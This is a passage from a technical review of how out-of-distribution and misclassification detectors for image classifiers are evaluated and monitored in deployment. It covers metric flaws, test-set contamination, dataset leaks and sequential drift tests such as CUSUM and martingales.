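The last three rows need some care because of how Jaeger and colleagues tested new classes. They mixed clean and new-class images, counted every new-class image as an error and removed the clean images that the classifier got wrong. Removing those images kept the focus on new classes, but it also means that photographs like E don't count. The Mahalanobis distance is worse than MSP at ranking errors on clean images, as the first row suggests, but this weakness can't lower its score in the new-class tests.

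The new-class scores also depend heavily on δ. When all the remaining clean predictions are right, a perfect ranking still has an AURC of

δ + (1 − δ) ln(1 − δ)

With the full test sets and a clean accuracy of 91.6%, δ is about 0.55 for CIFAR-10 and 0.76 for SVHN, so the lowest possible scores are about 189 and 417. MSP is 49 points above the minimum on CIFAR-10 and 39 above it on SVHN, so the SVHN house numbers were not harder to detect, despite the much higher score. The comparison is also imperfect because the two scores came from separately tuned networks whose accuracy may differ.

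Rounding can also make the softmax baseline look worse than it is. A vision transformer's top probability is often so close to 1 that 32-bit numbers round it to exactly 1, and all such predictions then tie. On clean CIFAR-10 images, using 64-bit numbers raised the baseline's AUROC for detecting errors from 0.859 to 0.949. Studies that did not use 64-bit numbers may have compared their new detectors with an unfairly weak baseline.

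### A flaw in the measure

Two years later, a group that included several of the benchmark's creators criticised its main measure, AURC. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) shows that AURC gives too much weight to errors with very high confidence. An error near the top of the confidence ranking raises the selective risk at almost every coverage level, especially when the system has accepted few other inputs.

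*Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) gives the exact weight of an error as −ln(1 − G), where G is the fraction of inputs with lower confidence than the error. The weight is 0.69 for an error with higher confidence than 50% of inputs, 4.6 at 99% and 6.9 at 99.9%.

Traub and colleagues propose dividing the number of accepted errors by the number of all inputs instead of the number accepted. The area under the resulting curve, called AUGRC, is the average chance, over all coverages, that an input is an accepted error. The weight of an error is then G, so it can never exceed 1.

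Suppose two detectors each rank ten predictions, two of which are wrong. The first detector ranks the errors first and last, and the second ranks them fifth and sixth. Both have an AUROC of 0.5 for separating right from wrong predictions and an AUGRC of 0.11. But AURC, computed as a simple average, is 0.30 for the first and 0.15 for the second. An operator who plans to accept only the most confident predictions may well prefer the second detector. Traub and colleagues would advise that operator to measure selective risk at the planned threshold and use AUGRC for general comparisons.

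In their tests of 13 scores, the new measure substantially changed the rankings on five of six datasets. This casts doubt on the finer comparisons in FD-Shifts, but its main result has held up for errors on clean images. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) used both measures and found that simple probability scores were best at detecting misclassified clean images, for both convolutional networks and vision transformers.

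On shifted datasets, the best scores depended on the network. In convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes did best when the shifted images resembled the clean ones, and scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the shifted images differed more from the clean ones. In vision transformers, most of the best scores measured how badly the main directions of the clean features reconstruct an input.

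Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then tried to predict a shortlist of good detectors from eight measurements of the training features, such as how tightly each class clusters around its average. They fitted the predictor on one type of convolutional network and applied it to another. The shortlist cut the average shortfall from the best possible choice by 55% to 80% compared with always using the strongest single detector. However, that figure is based on the best detector on the shortlist, and an engineer without labelled shifted data wouldn't know which one that was.

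### Better scores from accepting more mistakes

A new-class test often also contains a covariate shift, because the new images come from a different source. A detector can then do well by responding to the style of the images. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) tried to separate the two effects in *ImageNet-OOD*. Their dataset has 31,807 images from 637 new classes, all taken from the same larger collection as ImageNet's familiar classes, so the new photographs look much like the familiar ones.

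They tested nine scores on 13 convolutional networks. The table gives the average AUROC for four of the scores. Max-Logit uses the highest logit without converting it to a probability. ViM adds a measure of how far the features lie outside their usual directions, and ASH-B simplifies the features before scoring. OpenImage-O is an older set of new-class images from a different source.

| Score | New classes, OpenImage-O | New classes, ImageNet-OOD | Errors, ImageNet-OOD |
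|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.846 | 0.798 | 0.869 |
| Max-Logit | 0.879 | 0.805 | 0.841 |
| ViM | 0.889 | 0.798 | 0.825 |
| ASH-B | 0.901 | 0.795 | 0.810 |

On OpenImage-O, the newer scores beat MSP by 0.03 to 0.06. On ImageNet-OOD, none of the nine beat it by as much as 0.01. MSP is clearly best in the last column, where the detector has to separate correct predictions on clean images from everything else.

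Max-Logit is slightly better than MSP at detecting new classes but worse at detecting errors, even though every new-class image counts as an error. Yang and colleagues compared the rankings group by group and traced the difference to misclassified clean images, which Max-Logit ranked as more normal than MSP did, as Xia and Bouganis had found with energy. The two scores ranked the new-class images almost identically.

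The newer scores also react strongly to harmless changes. Yang and colleagues zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, which the classifier still labelled correctly with 98% confidence. MSP still ranked the zoomed picture as more normal than 95.3% of the new-class images. ViM had ranked the original as more normal than 99% of those images, but the figure fell to 61.6% for the zoomed version. Every score also rated sketches of familiar classes as more abnormal, on average, than photographs of new classes.

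Some of this sensitivity does not depend on what the network has learned. Five untrained networks with random weights still scored blurred images as abnormal and noisy ones as normal. New-class images from ImageNet-OOD scored close to 0.5, as expected.

### Does the ranking really change?

In *Expecting The Unexpected*, Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023) reached the opposite conclusion about rankings. They built BROAD, a benchmark with twelve datasets and five kinds of shift: new classes, adversarial attacks, computer-generated images, corruptions, and photographs that show two familiar classes at once. They report that the relative performance of detectors was "remarkably consistent" between detecting shifts and detecting errors, so an engineer may not have to choose between the two goals.

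Their own results for a vision transformer support this only in part. Under adversarial attacks, the same four of the 17 existing scores were best at detecting shifts and at detecting errors. Under corruptions, MSP ranked 15th for shifts but fourth for errors, while a score called DICE ranked second for shifts and 14th for errors.

The design of the error test also makes the two targets more likely to agree. It compares wrong predictions on shifted images with correct predictions on clean ones, so it leaves out photographs like C and E, the only kinds on which the targets disagree. The Mahalanobis distance averaged over all layers was the best existing score for corruptions, with an AUROC of 0.956 for shifts and 0.991 for errors. In a separate test of errors on clean images, its AUROC was 0.549, barely better than guessing, compared with 0.892 for MSP.

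BROAD's other main result, that every existing score did badly on at least one kind of shift, is less open to dispute. The same Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.261 on photographs with two familiar classes, so it usually rated them as more normal than clean images.

Guille-Escuret and colleagues combined several scores by modelling how they vary together on correctly classified clean images. With the vision transformer, the combination averaged an AUROC of 0.844 across the five kinds of shift, compared with 0.776 for the best single score. A faster combination of five scores reached 0.827 and added about 25% to the computing time. It had the best average for detecting errors, 0.910 compared with 0.861, which suggests that one detector can find both shifts and errors reasonably well.

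### The case for detecting shifts

The strongest practical argument for the shift target is that it requires no correct labels. An engineer who has a thousand pictures from a new camera knows where they came from, but someone has to label them before she can count the classifier's errors. The harm check in *Failing Loudly* needs some labels for the same reason. The error target also changes with the classifier. A retrained network makes different mistakes, so every error test has to be repeated.

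When an input belongs to a new class, any label the classifier gives is wrong, so detecting the shift is the same as detecting the error. Finding such inputs is also useful for collecting data and teaching a classifier new classes over time, as Yang and colleagues mention. If tractors keep arriving at the car park, the owner may want to add a tractor class, and a detector that labels both tractors and badly parked vans "probable errors" is less helpful for doing so.

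Sometimes the shift matters even when the label is correct. Guille-Escuret and colleagues give two examples: an operator may need to know that an image is computer-generated, and a failed adversarial attack still shows that someone is trying to fool the system. Detecting a gradual change may also give warning of later errors. In the brightness example, an alarm at factor 2 would come while most labels were still right, leaving time to adjust the camera before accuracy fell to 0.379.

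The choice of target also affects how to read Li and colleagues' criticism of confidence scores. A low MSP on an ambiguous clean photograph is a false alarm for a shift detector but useful to an error detector, because the predicted label is more likely than usual to be wrong. MSP fails on confident errors under either target.

### Monitors for landing aircraft

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested both kinds of monitor on an object detector that finds the runway during landing and draws a box around it. An output counts as wrong if the system misses the runway, places the box too inaccurately or draws a box where there is no runway.

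The shift monitor uses only the image. It measures brightness, saturation, the amount of edge detail and a statistic of pixel variety, and rejects the image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images. The error monitor rejects an output if the network's internal features fall outside the ranges seen with correct detections. A third monitor uses other sensors to check whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the range the system was designed for.

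The table gives results for 2,212 synthetic test images, first unaltered and then with added fog or noise. Each figure is a percentage of all the images in its row.

| Images | Wrong outputs | Shift monitor: wrong rejected | Shift monitor: correct rejected | Error monitor: wrong rejected | Error monitor: correct rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20.2 | 4.1 | 15.0 | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| Light fog | 24.2 | 8.9 | 31.1 | 5.0 | 7.6 |
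| Dense fog | 29.3 | 28.1 | 66.6 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Light noise | 31.9 | 31.9 | 67.9 | 3.9 | 11.4 |
| Strong noise | 81.6 | 81.6 | 18.4 | 4.7 | 8.5 |

On unaltered images, the two monitors stopped about the same number of errors, but the shift monitor rejected more than twice as many correct outputs. It rejected 19.1% of the images. The errors it stopped made up 4.1% of all images, compared with 3.9% if the same number of images had been rejected at random. The error monitor stopped about twice as many errors as random rejection would have at its own rejection rate.

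Once the images were corrupted, however, the shift monitor stopped more errors than the error monitor in 14 of the 15 combinations of corruption and strength, partly because it rejected nearly everything in several of them. Rejecting nearly everything is wasteful under light noise, where two-thirds of the outputs were still correct, but sensible under strong noise, where four-fifths were wrong. The error monitor caught only about 6% of the errors under strong noise. Dario and colleagues suggest that it is more easily disturbed because it relies on the same network that the noise disrupts.

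Dario and colleagues recommend using the monitors in sequence, with the shift monitor removing clearly abnormal images before the error monitor checks the rest. Outputs were wrong for 20.2% of the unaltered images. All three monitors together stopped nearly half of these errors (9.7% of all images), but they also rejected 31.1% of all images despite a correct output. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have stopped errors on about 8.2%. Dario and colleagues consider the loss of correct outputs too high for use in a safety-critical system.

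## How can mistakes in building the test set distort the result?

If a test image is labelled wrongly, a detector's correct decision can be scored as a mistake. Suppose the engineer at the car park downloads a thousand street scenes, labels them all as new classes and mixes them with her clean pictures. If some of the scenes have a van, a known class, in the background, a per-input detector that accepts them is arguably right, but she will count each acceptance as a missed shift.

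### Familiar objects among the shifted images

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, found that most of the out-of-distribution test sets used with ImageNet classifiers contain objects from ImageNet's own classes. They checked 400 random images from each of eleven sets and counted those showing an object from any of the 1,000 classes, ignoring unclear cases. Sometimes a whole class overlaps, as with "hayfield" in Places, a collection of scenes, and "hay" in ImageNet. In other cases an ImageNet object happens to be in the picture, such as a plate beside a table knife or a zebra among the striped textures.

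It is easy to work out what this does to a perfect detector of new classes. Let c be the fraction of the supposedly new images that show familiar objects, and suppose the detector scores those exactly like clean images. A truly new image always outscores a clean one, but an image with a familiar object does so only half the time, so

AUROC = (1 − c) × 1 + c × 0.5 = 1 − c/2

FPR95 is 0.95c, because the detector accepts 95% of the familiar images just as it accepts 95% of the clean ones.

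| Test set | Images with familiar objects | AUROC of a perfect detector | FPR95 of a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 0.70 | 56.5% |
| Species | 57.0% | 0.72 | 54.2% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 0.79 | 39.5% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 0.87 | 24.3% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 0.98 | 4.7% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 0.99 | 2.4% |

Real detectors can beat these figures, which is a bad sign. Zhang and colleagues, who built OpenOOD v1.5, compared AUROCs on the full sets with AUROCs on the images that had passed the manual check. MSP on a ResNet-50 scored 0.806 on all of Places, well above the perfect detector's 0.70, and 0.860 on the checked images. If 59.5% of the full set shows familiar objects, then

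0.806 = 0.405 × 0.860 + 0.595 × B

which gives B ≈ 0.77. In other words, an image with a familiar object looked more abnormal than a clean one about 77% of the time, and the test counted this as success.

The fault therefore favours weaker networks. In one example from Bitterwolf and colleagues, a photograph of a flying fox has oranges in the background. A vision transformer confidently recognises the oranges and loses a point. A ResNet-50 guesses "squirrel monkey" with low confidence and gains one. An operator who cares only about the main subject might want the flying fox flagged anyway, but these benchmarks assume that a new-class image contains no familiar object at all. (A batch test for any shift would be right to raise an alarm on a batch of Places images, hay or no hay, because they do come from another distribution.)

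Removing the contaminated images from the Species sample lowered a vision transformer's FPR95 by 25.6 percentage points with MSP and by 33.2 with the Mahalanobis distance. On Places, the drops were 19.6 and 26.3 points. The mistakes in the test sets had made the difference between the two scores look smaller than it was.

Zhang and colleagues saw large changes only on Species and Places, and consider it reasonable to keep using the full versions of SSB-hard, Textures and OpenImage-O. This is doubtful for SSB-hard. MSP's AUROC there rose only from 0.721 to 0.756, but the checked subset has just 208 images, and the same calculation as for Places gives B ≈ 0.67. The change was small mostly because the ResNet-50 failed to recognise the familiar objects. A detector that recognised them would lose much more AUROC.

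Bitterwolf and colleagues also built a new test set, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), with 5,879 images in 64 classes. They inspected every image themselves and removed any that contained, or might contain, an object from an ImageNet class. They rejected Sumatran orangutans because ImageNet has a class "orangutan", even though that class's species name refers to the Bornean orangutan. The screen showed a vision transformer's top five guesses for each image to help them remember the 1,000 ImageNet classes. This may have made them slightly better at catching objects that vision transformers recognise.

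For a vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, ViM was the best score on the older sets. On NINCO the Mahalanobis distance was best, and a variant of it rose from sixth place to second. This change can't be attributed to cleaning alone, since NINCO also contains different classes. Averages also hide large differences between classes. The Mahalanobis distance had a mean FPR95 of 27.5% over the 64 classes, but in the class-by-class results a pre-trained vision transformer using this score accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which it often took for sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, which it confused with bagels.

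### A trained class used as a new one

Balachandran found a different fault while testing a per-input detector on scanned documents. The detector fits a single Gaussian to a network's responses to clean training documents and flags anything far from the centre. With memos as the "new" class, its AUROC was 0.326, much worse than guessing, even though a linear classifier with access to the tags could separate the memos perfectly.

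The network had already trained on the memos, and the detector had used the same training memos to learn what clean documents look like. The detector was therefore right to accept them, but the test counted this as an error.

Suppose a detector is trained on letters, memos and forms, and the experimenter mistakenly tags the memos in the test set as shifted. This mistake alone would explain an AUROC near 0.5. For the AUROC to fall well below that, memos must look more normal than letters and forms, which can happen if they lie near the centre of the training data. For example, a single feature might average −1.2 for letters, 0 for memos and 1.2 for forms, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class. The overall centre is 0, so memos tend to be closer to it than letters and forms are. If the detector scores documents by their distance from the centre, the AUROC is about 0.32.

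Balachandran then deleted the memos from the training data and retrained the network, and the mean AUROC over five runs was 0.911. Retraining might have changed other things too, but another check used the original network, with advertisements as the new class. Unlike the memos, advertisements had been absent from its training data, and the AUROC was 0.936.

A leak can push the score below chance, but it doesn't always. In 20 deliberate leaks with CIFAR images, the better of two standard detectors had AUROCs from 0.25 to 0.78. The highest values were for cats, which lie at the edge of the training data in feature space. Refitting the detectors, but not the network, without the leaked class raised the range to 0.81–1.00.

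Balachandran proposes a quick check that flags a possible leak when a linear classifier with access to the tags reaches at least 0.95 while the best ordinary detector stays below 0.65. This rule caught 18 of the 20 leaks and gave one false alarm in 32 clean settings. Across 24 standard pairs of image datasets, it flagged only one, a network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested with CIFAR-10, which is a hard pair but has no leak. The original mistake was in a split from Balachandran's own earlier audit, so there is little sign that it is common in standard image benchmarks, though the audit did not cover tests at the scale of ImageNet.

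Pre-training is a related concern because a large network may have already seen the "new" classes, as EVA02-L had with those in ImageNet-OOD. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked for this effect by separating the NINCO classes that also occur in ImageNet-21k from those that don't. Networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21k had no clear extra advantage on the overlapping classes.

### When the choice of data picks the winner

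The same detectors can rank differently on two test sets even when every tag is correct. Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, compared eleven strong per-input detectors with CIFAR-10 as the clean data. On SVHN house numbers, six of them had AUROCs between 0.993 and 0.998, too close to rank with any confidence. On CelebA faces, the same six ranged from 0.796 to 0.998. CSI, nominally the best detector on SVHN, came seventh on CelebA.

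The choice of clean dataset can also reverse which score performs better. In OpenOOD v1.5, a score based on the distance to the nearest training examples had an AUROC 0.026 higher than MSP's on CIFAR-10 with similar new classes, but 0.049 lower on ImageNet. ASH's AUROC was 0.128 lower than MSP's on CIFAR-10 and 0.022 higher on ImageNet.

Tuning a detector on the same kind of shift it will be tested on can make the problem worse. One of the eleven detectors that Yoon and colleagues compared had some of its parameters tuned on held-out images from each shifted dataset before it was tested on that dataset. An operator can't tune a detector this way for shifts that nobody has seen yet.

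*A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (Shafaei, Schmidt and Little, 2019) proposed a scheme with three datasets to avoid tuning and testing a detector on the same outliers. The experimenter trains on clean data, uses one outlier dataset to choose the threshold and any other settings, and then measures accuracy on a mixture of clean inputs and a different outlier dataset. The experimenter repeats this for every combination of outlier datasets and averages the results. Clean and shifted inputs have equal weight (δ = 0.5), so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

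The three-class example from the car park shows why the third dataset matters. If an engineer chose the MSP threshold using foggy vans, the detector would work well on other foggy images but miss the tractor, because the classifier confidently labelled it as a lorry.

Shafaei and colleagues ran more than 10,000 experiments and found that tests with only two datasets gave misleadingly good results. Under their scheme, which set aside outliers for tuning, the accuracy of the methods of the time fell toward chance as the images became larger and more realistic. Later methods have done better on large photographs. In OpenOOD v1.5, which also sets aside outliers for tuning, ASH reached an AUROC of 0.957 on new classes very different from those in ImageNet, but only 0.782 on similar ones.

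De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, studied zero-shot detectors, which compare an image with written class names and need no training on the classes. They report that the best of five detectors changed in 7 of 13 deployment settings when they replaced the underlying vision-language model, CLIP, with one of two alternatives. The data stayed the same within each setting, so the result is evidence that a ranking may change with the model, not that it depends on the choice of shifted data.

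Their comparison of 17 clean datasets is closer to the point. These are some of the FPR95 figures with CLIP, in per cent:

| Clean data | MaxLogit | MCM | Mahalanobis | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75 | 61 | 96 | 47 |
| Bird species | 2 | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| Satellite images | 61 | 98 | 0 | 38 |
| CIFAR-100 | 65 | 83 | 39 | 89 |
| MNIST | 24 | 32 | 0 | 70 |

MaxLogit measures how strongly an image matches its best class name, while MCM measures how far that name stands out from the others. Neither score generally determines the other, so a dataset can favour either one. NegLabel adds names of unfamiliar things, an approach that helped a lot when the added names were right. But for CIFAR-100 and MNIST it selected nearly the same words as for ImageNet, and it did worse than MCM on both datasets. All seven detectors in the full comparison had an FPR95 above 80% on at least one dataset.

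The contamination described earlier may affect some of these figures. Most of the 17 datasets share one pool of shifted images, and De la Jara and colleagues did not remove images whose classes overlap with the clean ones. They did exclude a texture dataset from their averages because the pool contained textures from the same source. The reversals are large enough that overlap probably doesn't explain all of them, but individual entries are less reliable than they look.

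### Resolution and file format

Images from two merged datasets often differ in how they were collected, resized and saved. A detector can then use these differences, rather than the content of the images, to tell the datasets apart.

Suppose the engineer shrinks all her photographs from 256 × 256 pixels to 32 × 32. For the clean ones, her software averages each block of 64 pixels. For the shifted ones, a different program keeps only one pixel from each block. If the camera noise is independent between pixels and has a standard deviation of 8 brightness levels, averaging reduces it to 1, while keeping single pixels leaves it at 8. A per-input detector that responds to this noise could get a nearly perfect AUROC even if both sets showed the same vans. A batch test would also correctly detect a difference, but one the engineer had introduced by resizing the two sets differently.

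Zhang and colleagues exclude two widely used test sets, the resized versions of the LSUN and Tiny ImageNet image collections, because they contain "obvious artifacts" that make detection trivial. Detectors plausibly pick up such artifacts, since Yang and colleagues found that even untrained networks score blurred images as abnormal and noisy ones as normal.

The argument about file format rests more on how compression works. JPEG, for example, processes an image in small blocks and discards some fine detail, so it leaves a pattern that a lossless format does not. De la Jara and colleagues found one photograph, filed under "igloo" in Places, that is also in ImageNet's validation set. The two copies have the same size and differ only in their encoding, which changes a typical pixel value by about 0.7 on a scale of 0 to 255. A detector that accepted one copy and flagged the other could only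 be responding to the encoding. Nobody has shown that a detector does this, but one that did would score higher on a test that labels one copy clean and the other shifted.

The engineer can check whether image processing affects the result by resizing and saving some clean pictures in the same way as the shifted ones. If the detector flags these copies more often than the originals, part of its score comes from the processing. Taking both groups from one collection also helps, as in ImageNet-OOD, although a batch test can detect differences even between MNIST's own training and test images.

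### What a sound protocol checks

OpenOOD v1.5, a shared benchmark for per-input detectors, includes several safeguards. For its CIFAR-10 test, Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places because their content overlapped with the clean classes. They report results separately for new classes similar to the clean ones and for more distant ones. They train each network three times, except in the full ImageNet test. They also keep validation and test images separate, and the shifted images in the two sets have no classes in common.

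That last rule is weaker than the one Shafaei and colleagues set. For ImageNet, the 1,763 shifted validation images come from OpenImage-O, and the rest of OpenImage-O serves as a test set. The two sets have different classes but the same source, so a method could still adapt to the way those photographs were collected and saved. Tuning on one dataset and testing on others would prevent this.

Large photographic test sets also miss very simple failures. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore supply 17 "unit tests", each with 400 synthetic images, such as plain black or white images and random noise. The images have the same sizes and file formats as randomly chosen ImageNet photographs, so a detector can't use either to identify them. A detector fails a unit test if its FPR95 is above 10%. Bitterwolf and colleagues report the number of failures separately, because an average over many classes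 could hide them.

The unit-test results would have been hard to predict from the results on photographs. With a pre-trained ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, ViM had a mean FPR95 of 41.5% on NINCO, and a score based on the angle between an image's features and the class averages had 42.6%. The angle-based score passed all 17 unit tests, but ViM accepted every black, white and grey image. An engineer who chose ViM for its slightly better average would therefore get no warning when something covered the car park's camera.

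## What do these tests establish about a classifier in use?

A single miss by a per-input detector proves that it has a blind spot, because a detector that accepts a picture taken through a covered lens will accept the same picture again. The miss doesn't show how often such pictures will arrive. A single miss by a batch test is weaker evidence of a blind spot, because even a test with a detection rate of 0.9 misses one shifted batch in ten by chance. Repeated misses, like those of the softmax test on weak noise in *Failing Loudly*, are stronger evidence.

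A pass covers only the conditions tested. If a batch test raises an alarm on all of 100 foggy batches, the engineer can be 95% confident that the test misses fewer than 3% of batches with the same kind and density of fog, the same δ and the same number of pictures. The softmax test's success on strong noise would have been a poor guide to how it handled weak noise. Passing on a mild shift doesn't guarantee passing on a stronger one either, because a classifier's confidence can rise as inputs move away from the training data.

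### Assumptions that a live stream breaks

In most of the batch tests described so far, the experimenter drew inputs independently, compared them with a fixed reference sample and knew where the shifted batch began and ended. Successive pictures from a car park's camera are not independent, and the operator doesn't know in advance when a shift will begin or end.

Suppose the camera takes three nearly identical pictures of each vehicle. A batch of 900 pictures then contains only 300 vehicles, so its chance differences from the reference sample are about √3 times as large as they would be with 900 independent pictures. With a large reference sample, a KS test designed to raise false alarms on 5% of clean batches would raise them on about 57%. The engineer could keep one picture per vehicle, but vehicles that arrive together share the same light and weather, so some dependence between pictures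 would remain.

The reference sample can also go out of date. Interviewees in *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* commonly reported drift, and the study lists new treatment guidelines and a switch of laboratory hardware among the causes. The mix of patients can change within weeks. *A Prospective Observational Study to Investigate Performance of a Chest X-ray...*, which tested a tool at 12 US hospitals, reported COVID-19 in 20.4% of cases in one week of November 2020 and in 4.8% between January and mid-March 2021. Part of that fall may come from selection, because the later sample included only X-rays that had triggered the tool's decision support.

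Comparing each week's pictures with the previous week's hides slow changes. If dirt on the lens raises the average abnormality score by 0.05 standard deviations a week and the scores are normally distributed, the KS distance between consecutive weeks is about 0.02, well below the critical value of 0.061 for two samples of 1,000 pictures. The weekly test would rarely detect this change, although after 20 weeks the distance from the original pictures would be 0.38. Comparing each week with a fixed reference sample would probably reveal the change within about a month, but it would also raise alarms every winter when the days get darker.

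No one knows where a shifted batch begins and ends, either. If the camera takes 1,000 pictures a day and fog affects the 100 taken between seven and nine in the morning, then δ is 1 for those two hours and 0.1 for the day. In the earlier dilution example, a test needed about 19 pictures at δ = 1 and 2,300 at δ = 0.1 for an even chance of detecting the shift. A test on the whole day would probably miss the fog that a test on those two hours would detect. But testing every two hours means running many more tests.

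### The cost of testing every day

If the engineer runs a batch test at the 5% level once a day on independent clean batches, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79

and over a year she should expect about 18 false alarms. A Bonferroni correction would lower the daily level to 0.05/30, or about 0.0017, but this works only if she decides in advance to stop after 30 tests.

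In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) used simulated data to test a lower bound on an average. The bound was designed to have a 10% chance of being wrong, and it did when they calculated it once. When they recalculated it as each new value arrived, the chance that it had been wrong at some point soon exceeded 10%.

For monitoring with no end date, they consider corrections that give each successive test a smaller share of the permitted error. One sets the significance level of test number i to (6/π²) × 0.05/i², so that the levels add up to 0.05 over an endless series. On day 30 the level is about 0.00003, and a KS test with a large reference sample needs roughly three times as many pictures as at the 5% level. If the level is halved with each test instead, the KS test needs more than six times as many on that day.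 Both corrections also test each day separately, so a week of slightly abnormal days counts for no more than one such day.

### Accumulating evidence

The statistician E. S. Page addressed this weakness in 1954 with the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. Let z_t be the average abnormality score on day t, measured in standard deviations above the mean for clean days. The engineer updates a running total

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k)

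and raises an alarm when it exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k makes the total drift back to zero on clean days, while a lasting shift makes it climb.

With k = 0.5 and h = 5, CUSUM raises false alarms on clean, normally distributed scores about 940 days apart on average, and it detects a lasting rise of one standard deviation after about ten days. A test that uses each day's data alone, with the same average time between false alarms, would take about 52 days. The single-day test is faster on a sudden large shift. It would detect a rise of four standard deviations on the first day more than 80% of the time, whereas CUSUM would usually need two days. According to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, researchers have used CUSUM in medical AI both to identify out-of-distribution inputs and to follow a model's performance over time.

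CUSUM requires the mean and standard deviation of the clean scores. A conformal martingale requires only a p-value for each new input, based on its rank among earlier or reference inputs. If the order of the inputs carries no information, these p-values are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1. The monitor places imaginary bets against that assumption, starting with a stake of 1 and, for example, multiplying it by 1.5 − p after each input. On clean data this factor averages 1, so the stake does not tend to grow, but a series of small p-values makes it grow quickly.

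By Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake ever reaches a value c on clean data is at most 1/c. An alarm that goes off when the stake reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever going off on clean data, however often the engineer checks. An alarm is evidence about the stream as a whole and doesn't identify which inputs are shifted.

The share of shifted inputs, δ, affects this method too. If every input has a p-value of 0.1, the stake grows by a factor of 1.4 with each input and passes 20 at the ninth. At δ = 0.1, with the other p-values evenly spread, the stake typically shrinks under the same betting rule. With a more cautious factor, 1 + 0.44(0.5 − p), the stake would grow, but would take about 340 inputs to reach 20.

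Podkopaev and Ramdas tested martingales on a simulated change in the mix of two classes that lowered accuracy by more than ten percentage points. When the data had shifted before monitoring began, the martingales didn't grow, because the shifted inputs were consistent with one another. Using a fixed sample of clean reference inputs avoids this failure. When the shift came after 100 clean inputs, only a small fraction of the martingales detected it. Slow drifts were hard to detect, and harmless drifts produced much the same curves as harmful ones.

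### Tracking harm with labels

Podkopaev and Ramdas propose monitoring the classifier's loss directly. From a labelled set of clean inputs they calculate U, an upper bound on the normal error rate. As labels arrive for new inputs, they keep updating L_t, a lower bound on the average error rate since monitoring began, and raise an alarm when

L_t > U + tolerance

The bound L_t holds at all times simultaneously, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below the chosen level. The method requires a loss with a known maximum and inputs that are independent, though their distribution can keep changing. The labels may arrive late and may cover only some of the inputs.

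In one test, a classifier of handwritten digits received either clean or fully corrupted images (δ = 1), with a tolerance of ten percentage points. Blurring and added zigzag lines did little harm, and only moving the digits to one side consistently triggered the alarm. In a second test, on CIFAR-10, the system gave a set of possible labels for each image, and a set that left out the correct label counted as an error. Of three strengths of fog, only the densest was consistently harmful.

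An error rate averaged since the start responds slowly to changes in a long-running system. Suppose the car park's classifier has misclassified 4% of 10,000 pictures when δ suddenly rises to 0.3 and its error rate to 14.8%. The average won't exceed the owner's limit of 7% until about 3,850 more pictures have arrived. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a version that starts a new test at every time point, which keeps earlier results from diluting later ones but guarantees only a minimum average time between false alarms.

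An alarm also comes sooner when the harm is greater. For a similar monitor, *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) gives an expected delay that shrinks as the rise in loss grows. At δ = 0.3, a one-off 95% lower bound on the error rate would have an even chance of exceeding the 7% limit after about 56 labelled pictures. At δ = 0.1, where the error rate is 7.6%, only just above the limit, it would need about 5,300. A bound that has to hold at all times would need more labels in both cases.

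These labels can be hard to get. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, states that sensitivity and specificity cannot be measured in real time during continuous monitoring. It suggests comparing the model's output with the radiologist's final report where possible, and retesting the model after relevant changes in equipment, protocols or patients.

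### Testing for harm without new labels

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, propose the Detectron, a batch test that needs labels only for clean inputs. Like the later alarm for tabular models by Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, it relies on deliberate disagreement, which is easier to learn on a shifted batch than on a clean one. It trains up to five further classifiers to give correct labels on the clean data and to contradict the original classifier on the new batch. The loss is

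(error on clean inputs) + λ × (failure to disagree on the new batch)

For a batch of n inputs, λ is 1/(n + 1), so disagreeing on the whole batch counts for less than labeling one clean input correctly. The test measures how varied the classifiers' predictions are and compares this with the variation on 100 clean batches of the same size.

Ginsberg and colleagues used three real shifts, each of which lowered accuracy: newly collected photographs for CIFAR-10, tissue slides from other hospitals and heart-disease records from other health systems. Every batch was fully shifted (δ = 1). These are the detection rates at a 5% false-alarm rate, next to those of the softmax test from *Failing Loudly*:

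| Shift | Softmax, 10 inputs | Detectron, 10 inputs | Softmax, 50 inputs | Detectron, 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.92 |
| Other hospitals' slides | 0.16 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Other heart-disease records | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 1.00 |

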